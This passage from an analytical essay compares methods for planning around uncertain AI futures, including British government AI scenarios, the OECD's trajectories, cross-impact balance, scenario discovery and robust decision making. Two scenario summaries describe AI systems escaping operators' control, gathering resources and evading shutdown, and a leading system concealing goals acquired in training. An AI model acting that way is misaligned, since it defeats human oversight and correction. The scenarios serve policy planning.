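| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers release powerful agents that cause both accidents and scientific breakthroughs. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", narrower systems work as intended and take people's jobs. In the "Wild West", police can't keep up with fraud committed with many tools from many countries. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" is about a system so general that it may be impossible to evaluate. In "AI Disappoints", progress slows and investors look elsewhere.

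The best argument for the longer method is probably that a two-by-two of capability and access would have forced the team to drop a scenario. It would have put "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" in the same quadrant, since both have capable AI controlled by a few companies. The final set would then have left out either mass job losses from reliable AI or the arrival of a system nobody can properly test.

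The team also deliberately left out futures that were largely benign. It wanted scenarios without British government action, so that departments could test policies in them, and most of its experts thought good outcomes would need such action.

### The scenarios of June 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, updates the set. The Office worked with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry, held workshops with officials from across government, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The Office says it used the same method as before, but it seems to have revised the five earlier scenarios instead of repeating the elimination and the vote.

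The new set has six critical uncertainties, because the Office separated the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it. The Office also moved constraints such as shortages of computing power from the access uncertainty to the capability one, and renamed safety "security". Capability has three trajectories. In the slow one, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In the middle one, it matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In the fast one, it outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks.

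| Scenario in the 2026 set | Trajectory | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Accelerated | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

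"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both include a slowdown after 2028 but differ in who has the technology. In "Slow Burn", a fall in the value of AI companies weakens the economy, most organisations limit what AI may do alone, and only the most junior jobs are badly affected. In "Open Frontier", freely available models are nearly as good as the best private ones. Low prices benefit both businesses and criminals, and systems that have escaped their operators' control occasionally gather resources and evade shutdown.

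The middle two scenarios assume the same technology but opposite effects on the labour market. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In "Augmented Growth", people stay in charge of most tasks, firms expand output instead of cutting staff, and unemployment holds steady. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies hold nearly all the market, most firms automate their remote jobs, and only half of the displaced workers find new work.

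In "Take-Off", AI systems speed up AI research until, from 2029, the best of them outperform experts in almost every field. The leading system conceals goals it acquired in training. Amid an arms race between America and China, people dismiss the warning signs and give it control of critical systems.

The scores are relative to the present, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026. In "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all software. A 1 for adoption still means widespread use.

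The scenarios again exclude any policy intervention by the British government. This makes sense for testing policies, because a department can't measure what its plan adds to a scenario that already includes it. But it also means that none of the five is the future the Office expects, unless it expects ministers to make no policy interventions for four years. The exclusion is also hard to maintain. In "Augmented Growth", allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, agree on international safety standards, and it isn't clear how Britain could do so without having a policy.

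Six factors with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations. The Office scores each factor on a five-point scale, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so each scenario stands for more than 3,000 possible sets of scores. That figure exaggerates how much the Office has left out, because many of these sets differ by only one point on one scale, and a plan would rarely succeed in one and fail in the other.

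The scores are also rough. The main text gives "Slow Burn" a 3 for access, but Annex C, which lists the changes since the first set, records a rise from 1 to 2. The mismatch appears in both the web version and the PDF edition from the Government Office for Science. The Office probably intended the 3, since its description of the accompanying chart also puts the score at around 3. The discrepancy doesn't affect the story, but an analyst who fed these scores into a model would be relying on inconsistent numbers.

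### How the range moved

Annex C matches each new scenario with its nearest predecessor, which makes it possible to see where the first set had been too narrow.

The Government Office for Science raised its lowest scenario from "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer. The low end of the 2023 capability axis, which had AI limited to "call and response" in 2030, was out of date by February 2026. By then, according to figures the Office takes from the evaluation organisation METR, the best systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours, up from four minutes two years earlier.

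This isn't a fault in itself, because people who start with a wide range should expect to discard part of it as they learn more, and the 2023 team had also included very capable AI. Among its possible turning points for 2025, the team listed AI services from authoritarian states selling worldwide because of their low price. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. This counts in favour of the "Wild West" scenario, but less than it would if the Office had published the document before the release. The document is dated January 2024 but was published in April 2025.

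The 2023 range was too narrow at the hopeful end. No scenario scored above 3 for cooperation, and the team had deliberately excluded benign futures. The Office added "Augmented Growth", which scores 5 for both cooperation and security, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The scenario also scores 4 for adoption and 2 for labour displacement. The Office needed the new factor for jobs to make this distinction, because a single scale for use could not describe a country where AI is everywhere and most people still have work.

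To make room, the Office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", now called "Take-Off", because the two overlapped. Both involved systems that people could not reliably control, but their scores were far apart. One had open access, poor safety and low use, while the other had closed access, fairly good safety and very high use. After the merger, no scenario has highly capable AI that anyone can download, and none has AI that beats experts at nearly everything and stays under control. A department preparing for abundance under safe superhuman AI, or for dangerous open models at the top of the capability range, will have to write its own scenario.

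"Open Frontier" covers some of this ground, but with less capable AI. The Office lowered the capability score from 3 in the "Wild West" to 1 to make the scenario represent a slowdown. The range seems to have moved at least as much as it widened. The Office can show more good outcomes than in 2023, but fewer kinds of extreme outcome.

### The OECD's single axis

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took a simpler approach. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They vary only capability, so they don't need to judge, for example, whether high adoption is consistent with low security. Governments have to work out the effects on jobs or conflict themselves.

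Three of the OECD's four scenarios correspond roughly to the British trajectories. The fourth, a stall, has no British counterpart, because even the lowest British score requires AI to improve substantially on its 2026 level. The Office therefore treats as settled a question that the OECD kept open in the same year, though it may well be right, and it presents continued improvement as one of its main findings. A ministry signing a twenty-year contract for data centres would want to know how the contract would turn out if progress stopped.

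The two exercises were not independent. Hamish Hobbs was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British scenarios, so officials should be careful about treating the similarities as independent confirmation.

### Adding up the influences

Some researchers want to replace part of the workshop with a more formal procedure. In 2006, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart introduced cross-impact balance analysis, another way to check whether a combination of outcomes makes sense. Experts score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders each outcome of every other factor, usually from +3 to −3, instead of judging whether two outcomes can go together.

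To test a combination, the analyst takes each factor in turn and adds up the influences of the rest of the combination on each of that factor's possible outcomes. The combination is consistent if, for every factor, the outcome included in the combination has a total at least as high as any alternative.

Suppose experts think poor safety hinders high use, scored −2, while high capability promotes it, scored +3. They give low use the opposite scores. In a future with capable but unsafe AI, high use totals +1 and low use −1, so high use is the consistent outcome. A workshop that had ruled out "unsafe and widely used" AI at the start would have excluded this future. "Take-Off" describes roughly this future, in which economic and military pressure leads people to adopt a system they have reason to distrust.

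The method requires more work from the experts because they must score how each factor influences the others in both directions. Five factors with two outcomes each need 80 scores instead of 40 judgements, and six factors with five outcomes each would need 750. Changing one score by a point can also change which combinations pass. But other people can see the scores and dispute them, which is hard to do with a workshop conversation.

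Some evidence suggests that the method finds futures that experts miss. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012), Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied it to a widely used set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. They found that the set under-represented some of the most internally consistent futures, in which coal fuelled economic growth. The original team had selected its stories by expert judgement, much as the British team did.

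### Choosing the set by its spread

After cross-impact balance has produced a list of consistent scenarios, an algorithm can pick a small set whose members differ most from one another. The simplest way to measure the distance between two scenarios is to add up the differences between their scores on every factor. The algorithm then compares all possible sets and picks, for example, the one whose two closest scenarios are furthest apart.

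Experts who vote for individual scenarios may choose five good ones that are fairly similar, because they never vote on the set as a whole. With thirteen candidates, a computer can compare all 1,287 possible sets of five almost instantly.

By this measure, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" were 11 points apart out of a possible 20 in the British scores for the 2023 set. Only one of the ten pairs was further apart, yet the Office merged these two. The closest pairs, each 5 points apart, were "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and the "Wild West", and "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". In the 2026 set, the closest pair is "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", at 8 points out of 24, so the new scenarios are somewhat better spread on their own scales.

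An algorithm that merged scenarios by the distance between their scores would have chosen different ones from the experts, but not necessarily the right ones. It gives a one-point difference in cooperation the same weight as a one-point difference in capability, and it doesn't account for whether two scenarios raise the same policy question. A minister worried about losing control of AI, for example, may not care much whether the system was open or closed. Distance is better used to check the experts' choice, since the Office would then have had to explain why it was merging two scenarios with such different scores.

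### Starting from the plan's failures

In scenario discovery, planners reverse the order of work, starting with a particular policy and asking under what conditions it fails. Robert Lempert, one of the RAND researchers who defined deep uncertainty, developed the technique with colleagues including David Groves and Benjamin Bryant.

The planners need a computer model that predicts how the policy would turn out for given values of the uncertain factors. They run it hundreds or thousands of times with different values and mark the runs in which the policy misses its target. They then use an algorithm to search for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share, and those conditions become the scenario.

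In an invented example, a scheme to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The algorithm picks out a scenario with two conditions, rapid displacement and few vacancies in care and construction, which occur together in 180 runs. The scenario contains 150 of the 200 failures, a coverage of 75%, and the scheme fails in 150 of its 180 runs, a density of 83%. Analysts look for high coverage and high density with as few conditions as possible. Adding a third condition might raise the density but would usually lower the coverage and make the result harder to explain.

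Lempert and Groves used this approach with a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan tended to do badly when three things happened together: the climate became drier, climate change cut deeply into imported supplies, and less rain reached the groundwater. An official can act on this scenario, for example by measuring the groundwater each year, because it specifies the conditions that would make the plan fail.

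Scenario discovery has two drawbacks for AI. It produces a new set of scenarios for each policy, whereas the Office wrote its scenarios for all departments to use. It also depends on how good the model is. Hydrologists can calculate reasonably well what happens to a river when it rains less, but economists don't agree on what happens to employment when AI performs as well as most office workers. Varying the numbers in a model thousands of times won't reveal a failure that the model leaves out. Scenario discovery would probably work better for a narrow question, such as the electricity supply for data centres, than for AI as a whole.

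In 2016, Henrik Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues suggested combining the last two ideas by first finding the conditions under which policies are vulnerable, then choosing from them a small set that is as diverse as possible.

### What five scenarios can miss

Any method that eliminates combinations can eliminate one that later happens. Of the four invented rules above, the one against unsafe and widely used AI sounded reasonable enough for 2023, and no scenario in the first set broke it. The set's two scenarios with poor safety scored only 2 and 3 for use. Three years later the Office published "Take-Off", which scored 1 for security and 4 for adoption. The 2023 team may have eliminated this combination or just not chosen it, but either way, departments that relied on the first set had no scenario for it.

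Striking out only logical contradictions, as defenders of morphological analysis would recommend, would hardly have narrowed the range. Tom Ritchey, whose version of the method the Office followed, distinguishes logical contradictions from pairings that are merely implausible in practice or undesirable. The Office says it removed combinations that were "particularly implausible or incoherent", which is a looser test. But it is hard to find even one logical contradiction among the 40 pairings, since people can use unsafe products and rivals can sign treaties. A strict test would have left the experts with nearly all 32 combinations, and the choice among them would have depended on the vote.

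Voting introduces its own bias, because the criterion for the first set was "diverse and interesting" and people tend to find a story interesting when it has villains, a turning point and plenty of detail. Each added detail makes the exact story less likely. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is about 11%. A future in which AI improves steadily and a few regulators cope imperfectly may lose the vote because it is dull, although it covers more of what could happen. The Office has since changed the criterion to "diverse and informative", which is better if voters can distinguish informative scenarios from interesting ones.

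It helps to write scenarios vividly, because officials have to imagine working in these worlds for an afternoon, and a dull one won't make them question their plans. But this doesn't justify choosing scenarios for their vividness, since a team could select combinations that cover the range of possibilities and then have storytellers bring them to life.

Five scenarios also can't cover the full range of possibilities. The six scales of 2026 make 15 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 possible pairings of scores, for a total of 375. The five scenarios contain 75 of these, or one in five. But if the team used only the two extremes of each scale and were willing to write up strange scenarios, six well-chosen scenarios could include every possible pairing of those extremes. The number of scenarios therefore limits coverage less than it first appears to.

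The Office can also say that it never meant the five scenarios to be a sample. It expects the real future to mix elements of several, encourages departments to write versions for their own areas, and tells them to test their plans against sudden shocks as well. The 2023 set included "wildcards", radical outcomes that the Office considered possible but unlikely by 2030, which brought back some of the excluded possibilities. A plan that fails in one of five varied scenarios has a weakness worth fixing, whatever the other 15,620 combinations contain, but it is less clear what a department learns when its plan works in all five.

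The most important gap is probably one that the Government Office for Science lists among its scenarios' limitations. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, so none of them combines a capability score of 3 or more with an adoption score below 4. The Office accepts that law, cost or public mistrust could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces, with fewer job losses as a result. A ministry that has already spent the tax revenue it expects from AI-driven productivity could test its budget against the three scenarios with the most capable AI, and still not have tested it against a future in which the technology works but hardly anyone uses it.

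## The case for preparing without predicting dates

In June 2026 the British government published AI scenarios without saying how likely any of them was. The Government Office for Science put such estimates outside its scope and told departments that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". British officials have defended foresight in similar terms for at least twenty years. Their reasons, and others from philosophers and decision theorists, mostly count against naming a year and give less support for refusing to state odds.

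### The Royal Society meeting

Sir David King previewed the two scans at the Royal Society in London on 24 May 2006. The other speakers were Sir Brian Bender, the senior civil servant at the Department of Trade and Industry, and Jeremy Bentham, who ran Shell's scenario team. "We do not claim to be able to predict the future," King said, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *FST Journal* (2006), which printed the talks. His office examined several possible futures to inform present decisions.

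In *Looking into the future* (2006), the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary of the evening, Bentham wants planners to replace the question "What will happen?" with "How do we respond to changes which may happen?" Shell started from trends it treated as settled, such as the growth of world population from 6 billion to 9 billion by 2050. It was unsure which forces would dominate among markets, social cohesion and the state's concern with security, so it wrote one scenario for each pair. In "Open Doors", markets and cohesion dominate, and the world economy grows by 3.8% a year. Growth is 3.1% in "Low Trust Globalisation", where markets and security dominate, and 2.6% in "Flags", where security and cohesion dominate.

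Bentham said that world output in 2025 would be 40% higher in "Open Doors" than in "Flags", though the two scenarios' growth rates would produce a gap of only about 26% over twenty years. He gave figures and a year for each scenario but declined to say which of the three would happen.

Some sceptical audience members asked what earlier Shell scenarios and Foresight projects had changed, and whether such work altered how ministers think. Speakers also said a key problem was forecasting public attitudes to things like privacy, because policies such as road pricing and identity cards depend on them. Preparing without predicting dates doesn't remove that problem, since a planner still has to decide which reactions to prepare for.

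In a 2016 article for civil servants, the Government Office for Science and its Cabinet Office partners listed "The future is open, not closed" as a core principle, meaning that several futures are possible and the government's choices help decide which one happens. They accepted forecasts for the short term, including official projections of the economy, population and aviation emissions, but said these methods are limited "beyond a certain point", which they did not specify. Past that point, officials use scenarios to work with the uncertainty instead of trying to resolve it.

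### Discoveries that nobody has made

These officials could have cited the philosopher Karl Popper, though none did. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history. Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, later gave the example of a Stone Age forecaster trying to predict the invention of the wheel. A forecaster who could explain exactly what a wheel is would already have invented it, so the invention would no longer be in the future.

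This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery but much less so about its timing. A mathematician can bet that somebody will prove a famous conjecture by 2040 without knowing the proof. A minister can likewise ask how likely AI is to outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030, without knowing which design will do it. The "Take-Off" scenario also defines its AI by what it can do.

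Popper also limited his conclusion to developments that depend on new knowledge, and AI depends on it only in part. Some progress comes from applying more computing power to known methods, and a forecaster can count chips and power stations. If further progress needs a new idea, the forecaster has little to go on except how often such ideas have appeared before. The Office thinks this would be the situation after its "Slow Burn" scenario, where transformative AI appears to require fundamentally new designs. Forecasters can accept Popper's argument and still give ranges, but it is a reason to make those ranges wide, and wider the further ahead they look.

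### How the public reacts

King's own argument was about how the public responds to new technology. He considered the British experience with stem cells a success and contrasted it with what he called the "GM debacle". The government had reviewed the science of genetically modified crops in detail and decided not to ban them, but had not allowed for how the public would react. Shoppers rejected the food, companies closed their British research laboratories, and King put the lost potential revenue at more than £2 billion a year. For stem cells, Britain already had a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, that could take on the new field, and Parliament held what he thought were productive debates.

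A forecast of dates would not have helped officials with GM crops, because they already knew the technology existed. They hadn't thought seriously about how people would react to it. The stem cell case also supports preparing without dates, perhaps better than King made clear. Parliament legislated for the regulator in 1990 to oversee fertility treatment and embryo research, eight years before anyone isolated human embryonic stem cells. Parliament didn't need to foresee that discovery to create a body that could deal with it.

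But King picked his two cases after he knew how they had turned out, and neither shows that odds would have been useless. An official who had asked in 1995 for the chance of a consumer boycott might have got a poor answer, or might have been told "one in three" and ordered a survey. King's description of the outcome as a fiasco also assumes that Britain should have wanted the industry. Someone who opposed GM food would say that the public had stopped a bad policy. More forecasting could not have settled that disagreement, because they could agree on every probability and still differ on whether the outcome was bad.

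### Policies that change the outcome

The 2016 article gives another reason, that officials' choices change the future they are trying to describe. In the 1930s and 1940s, the sociologist Robert Merton explained how some predictions come true because people believe them and others fail because people act on them. If a health ministry announces that robots will replace most carers by 2035, young people may stop training as carers. The resulting shortage pushes families to buy robots, and the prediction comes true partly because the ministry announced it. If the ministry instead forecasts a shortage of carers and pays to train more, the forecast turns out to be wrong because the training prevented the shortage.

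Forecasters ordinarily deal with the effect of policy by making the forecast conditional on a particular policy. A treasury can project its debt on the assumption that taxes stay the same, then change the taxes. For its AI scenarios of 2026, the Office had already assumed no policy intervention by the British government, so it could have asked its experts how likely each scenario would be on that assumption. The effect of British policy therefore can't explain why it didn't ask them.

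The argument is also weaker for some factors than for others. British ministers have considerable influence over how quickly hospitals and schools adopt AI. They have far less over when American or Chinese companies build a more capable system, so that timing is closer to something they can only forecast.

### The trouble with a single date

For the 2006 meeting, the Horizon Scanning Centre and the Foundation for Science and Technology prepared a report on planning for technological change. According to the Foundation's summary, new solutions might make existing approaches obsolete within as little as three years, so a department that fixed its budget around current technology risked being overtaken. In one case study, the armed forces had saved equipment and staff by adopting satellite navigation, but they had also lost older skills and systems and would be in serious trouble if the satellites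 failed.

The report warned about commitment in general, and theorists have extended the warning to dates. If a ministry believes that care robots will arrive in 2035, it may plan to cut training places in 2030 and be unprepared if the robots arrive in 2028 or never arrive. A date can also weaken the plan politically, because opponents can attack the date instead of the plan and supporters may lose interest once 2035 has passed. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that methods based on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when conditions are complex and deeply uncertain.

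These objections apply to a single date, but a range with probabilities avoids most of them. An official who hears that there is a 20% chance of arrival by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 25% chance of no arrival this century has no good reason to prepare only for 2035. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) shows how a range can guide preparation. It treats a wide span of timelines for very capable AI as plausible, including arrival before 2030, and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if the technology came early. This conclusion depends on the early end of the range rather than on a best guess.

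### What the officials refused

The 2006 scan papers included timescales despite these reasons. The robot-rights paper, for instance, had a timescale band starting at 21 years and a likelihood rating of one star. King also used timescales at the Royal Society, where his slides described what brain science could deliver "over the next 20 years". He said a handheld device for diagnosing animal disease would need ten years of testing and development, and that there was a "safety zone of 10 to 50 years" before a drug that let healthy people go without sleep would be on sale.

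That last range is very wide, but King still concluded from it that the government should start asking how to regulate such drugs. He could do so because only the lower end mattered. If a law takes five years to prepare and the drug is at least ten years away, the government has time. If the drug could plausibly arrive in three years, the government is already late. Planners can prepare without predicting dates, but they still need some idea of whether something could happen before the preparations are finished.

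The two generations of officials also left out different things. In 2006 the compilers gave rough likelihoods but left the furthest dates open-ended, while in 2026 the Office fixed the date at 2030 and omitted likelihoods. Neither followed its approach completely. The 2026 findings that AI capabilities will rise and that a few companies will remain dominant are forecasts, and the first is a confident one.

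The officials made forecasts when they felt sure and explored scenarios when they did not, but they refused to commit the government to an overall view of which uncertain future was most likely, or when it would arrive. That refusal is sensible for a minister facing journalists, but it doesn't mean an analyst advising the minister in private should have no such view. The claim that more data cannot resolve uncertainty also doesn't fit the Office's practice, since the Office revised the scenarios after three years largely because the evidence on AI had changed.

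*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the uncertainty as irreducible for now and advises governments to build expertise and monitoring that would be useful in many futures. But it also treats the recent shift towards shorter timelines as a real signal, because several independent methods show it. If human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, the shortest range the paper considers credible, many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time.

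### Robust decision making

Officials still have to make decisions when there are no agreed probabilities. The best-developed method for doing so is robust decision making, which Lempert, Steven Popper of RAND and Steven Bankes set out with colleagues in the early 2000s. In conventional analysis, experts agree on the most likely future or on a set of probabilities, then look for the option that does best. In *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006) start with the decision and ask which present actions can best bring about a desirable future.

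The work usually goes as follows.

1. Officials and the people affected list the options, the uncertain factors, and the results they care about. Analysts choose or build a model that connects them.
2. The analysts run every option through the model in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain factors. They don't say which future is likely.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which a promising option fails, using scenario discovery.
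4. Everyone compares the options, including what each gives up in good futures to do better in bad ones.
5. The analysts change the leading option to fix its weaknesses and run it again.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this approach with using models and data to describe a best-estimate future. Probabilities can still be used in the fourth step. Two officials who can't agree on the chance of rapid AI progress may both be able to say whether it is above one in ten, which is sometimes all the decision requires.

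Analysts can also assign probabilities to some factors and not to others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy. It takes 100 model structures from published work and finds the best policy under each, averaging over the uncertain numbers within that structure. It assigns no probabilities to the structures themselves, but tests each policy across all of them and chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret. That policy cuts emissions faster, so a robust plan isn't always a cautious compromise.

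### An example with regrets

Regret is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on inspectors, computing power and emergency plans for advanced AI. It can wait, build this capacity in stages, or commit to the full programme now. Its advisers score each option under three speeds of AI progress. The scores in this example are invented.

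| Option | Slow | Continued | Fast | Regrets (slow, continued, fast) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 2 | −20 | 0, 7, 26 | 26 |
| Build in stages | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2, 2, 6 | 6 |
| Commit now | 2 | 9 | 6 | 8, 0, 0 | 8 |

If progress is slow, waiting is best and scores 10. Committing scores 2, so its regret is 8. If progress is fast, committing is best and scores 6. Waiting scores −20, so its regret is 26. Under the minimax regret rule, a planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is building in stages, whose largest regret is 6, although it isn't the best option in any of the three futures.

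Under a different rule, max-min, the government would compare only each option's worst score and choose the option whose worst score is highest. It would commit now, because 2 is better than 0 or −20. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) finds that rule often too conservative. In this example, the rule doesn't count the fact that committing now would score six points lower than building in stages if progress were slow.

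Minimax regret is awkward too, because adding a bad option can change which of the other options it favours. Suppose an enthusiast proposes a crash programme that scores −20, −5 and 12. Nobody would choose it, since its regret under slow progress is 30, but it raises the best score under fast progress from 6 to 12. The maximum regret of building in stages then rises to 12, while that of committing stays at 8, so the rule now favours committing.

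The rule also depends on which futures the advisers include. If they had left out slow progress as too unlikely to consider, committing would have had no regret. Leaving a future out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, while every future they include counts equally.

### When probabilities change the answer

The same scores allow a comparison by expected value, which weights each result by its probability. Compared with committing, building in stages gains 6 if progress is slow, loses 2 if it continues and loses 6 if it is fast. It therefore has the higher expected value only if

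6 × P(slow) > 2 × P(continued) + 6 × P(fast).

Because the three probabilities add up to one, this is equivalent to P(slow) exceeding a quarter plus half of P(fast). If fast progress has a 20% chance, slow progress must have more than a 35% chance. With all three at one third, committing wins by 5.67 to 5, even though minimax regret favours building in stages. An official who gave fast progress a 60% chance would always prefer to commit, because slow progress would need more than a 55% chance and could have at most 40%.

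On the other hand, the government hardly needs probabilities to reject waiting. Waiting beats building in stages only if 2 × P(slow) is greater than 5 × P(continued) + 20 × P(fast). This is impossible if the chance of fast progress is more than one in eleven, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between slow and continued progress. Two advisers who put the chance of fast progress at 15% and 60% would be in deep uncertainty by Lempert's definition, but they could still agree not to wait. They might then disagree about whether to build in stages or commit, which would give the minister good reason to ask for their probabilities.

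Planning without probabilities can rule out bad options and sometimes find one that nearly everyone accepts, but it seems unable to go much further. When two decent options remain and each does better in a different future, choosing one means acting as if some probabilities were right, even if nobody wrote them down.

### Plans with signposts

Building in stages did well in the example because the government could start before it knew how fast progress would be. In adaptive planning, which develops this idea, planners choose a first step that is useful in most futures and list the assumptions on which the plan depends. They then pick signposts, observable developments that would show an assumption failing, and set a level for each one that triggers the next step. London's flood planners use this method in the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which ties major works to how far the sea has risen and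 how long construction takes, so they can build later if the sea rises more slowly than they expect.

Bentham also recommended signposts in 2006, but his were looser. He thought a campaign against world poverty pointed to "Open Doors", events in Bolivia and Venezuela to "Flags", and a new American law on company accounts to "Low Trust Globalisation". Because he found evidence for all three scenarios at once, Shell could not have used it to decide which to drop, and he didn't say what Shell should do in response. A useful signpost needs a threshold, a date for checking it and someone with the authority to act.

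A government might watch the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The METR figures that the Government Office for Science cites for software tasks imply that this length doubles roughly every three months. Suppose the second stage of the programme takes two years to build and has to be ready when AI can handle a month-long project, about 160 working hours. At that pace, the trigger for starting to build should have been a task length of around 45 minutes, which AI passed long ago. With a doubling time of seven months, the trigger should be about 15 hours.

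The government would therefore need to forecast the pace of progress to decide where to put the signpost. It wouldn't need to name the year in which AI can complete a month-long project, and it could correct the trigger as new measurements came in. With signposts, an error in the forecast does less harm, as long as what they measure changes slowly compared with the time it takes to respond. Sea level usually changes slowly enough, but recent AI may be improving too fast. The Office also cautions that METR's measure covers one kind of structured task and doesn't show how well AI does messier work.

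### Applications to AI policy

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies robust and adaptable enough to cope with almost any of them. According to the post, preparing for the one to three most likely scenarios is often futile.

Sytsma (2025) did this type of analysis for RAND in *Managing AI's Economic Future*. His economic model distinguishes horizontal automation, which replaces human workers in new tasks, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. He tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of futures that differed in how fast automation spreads, how much productivity improves and how far tasks depend on one another. For each package, he calculated the growth of income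 and inequality, the regret, and how often the package reached its goal.

The best policy packages for every objective included strong incentives for vertical automation. Whether the government should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads on its own. If a government wants to at least maintain past growth while managing inequality, Sytsma suggests strongly promoting vertical automation and moderately restraining horizontal automation. Many policies achieved moderate growth, but far fewer combinations of technology and policy produced transformative growth.

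This is more useful to a finance ministry than a forecast of the year AI replaces office workers, because it identifies an option that works in many possible futures and two quantities worth measuring. But, as with scenario discovery, the result depends on the quality of the model. Sytsma also describes robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across the scenarios, but that figure depends on the range of values he put into the model. A package that succeeds in 80% of the simulated futures has an 80% chance of succeeding in reality only if the simulations represent each kind of future in proportion to its actual likelihood, which nobody knows.

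RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* takes the more conventional approach of averaging. It simulates two economies from 2025 to 2045, one that embraces autonomous AI agents and one that limits AI to tools, with inputs drawn at random from assumed ranges. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and ends up nearly four times larger. A steady 3.8-point advantage would make it only about twice as large after twenty years, so a few simulations with very fast growth may account for much of the difference. The analysis also assumes that people solve the safety problems of autonomous AI. An official who relied on the average would miss the futures in which they don't, where a robust plan is most needed.

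Other work uses a handful of scenarios instead of simulating thousands. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) use four to examine what AI could do to the American federal budget, and World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* describes them. In one, AI raises everyone's income in proportion. In another, it raises only the incomes of the richest fifth. A third adds large job losses, offset by more work elsewhere. In the last, growth is faster still, many jobs disappear permanently and all the gains go to owners of capital. For each scenario, the economists estimate the budget without policy changes and then consider which taxes and spending would help. They conclude that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. They still start from a forecast, the Congressional Budget Office's projections for the next three decades.

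*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) compares three views of AI and work and argues that the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing which is right. The patient camp expects technical limits and slow adoption by companies, the excited camp expects many new jobs, and the alarmed camp fears that AI will take over whole occupations. Tawil uses the disagreements between them to identify indicators for policymakers to track. This is a good way to find signposts, because an indicator on which the camps' predictions differ can show which camp is closer to the truth.

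*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments manage the risks of their own AI use adaptively, treat different classes of risk differently, and set rules that would work in several possible futures to 2030. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) says national security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology.

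In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) offer the American government 23 "low-regret" recommendations. They wrote after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for the government to build the capacity to control the pace of AI research done by AI. The label is attractive because a minister could accept a low-regret recommendation without settling the argument about timing. Whether a recommendation deserves the label depends on which alternatives and futures are considered. Hiring a few dozen people who can test AI systems would probably qualify under any reasonable selection, since it costs little if progress stalls. Powers to halt a company's research would be harder to call low-regret, because they could do great harm if the government used them wrongly, and an official would want to know how likely the danger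 was before asking for them.

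## The case for dates and probabilities

A department that reads the five British AI scenarios has one budget to divide between them. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) wrote in *A Better Crystal Ball* that "every policy is a prediction." Peter Scoblic works on national security, and Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who has spent decades measuring the accuracy of political forecasts. They wanted governments to keep writing scenarios but also to estimate which one was approaching.

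### Weights hidden in a budget

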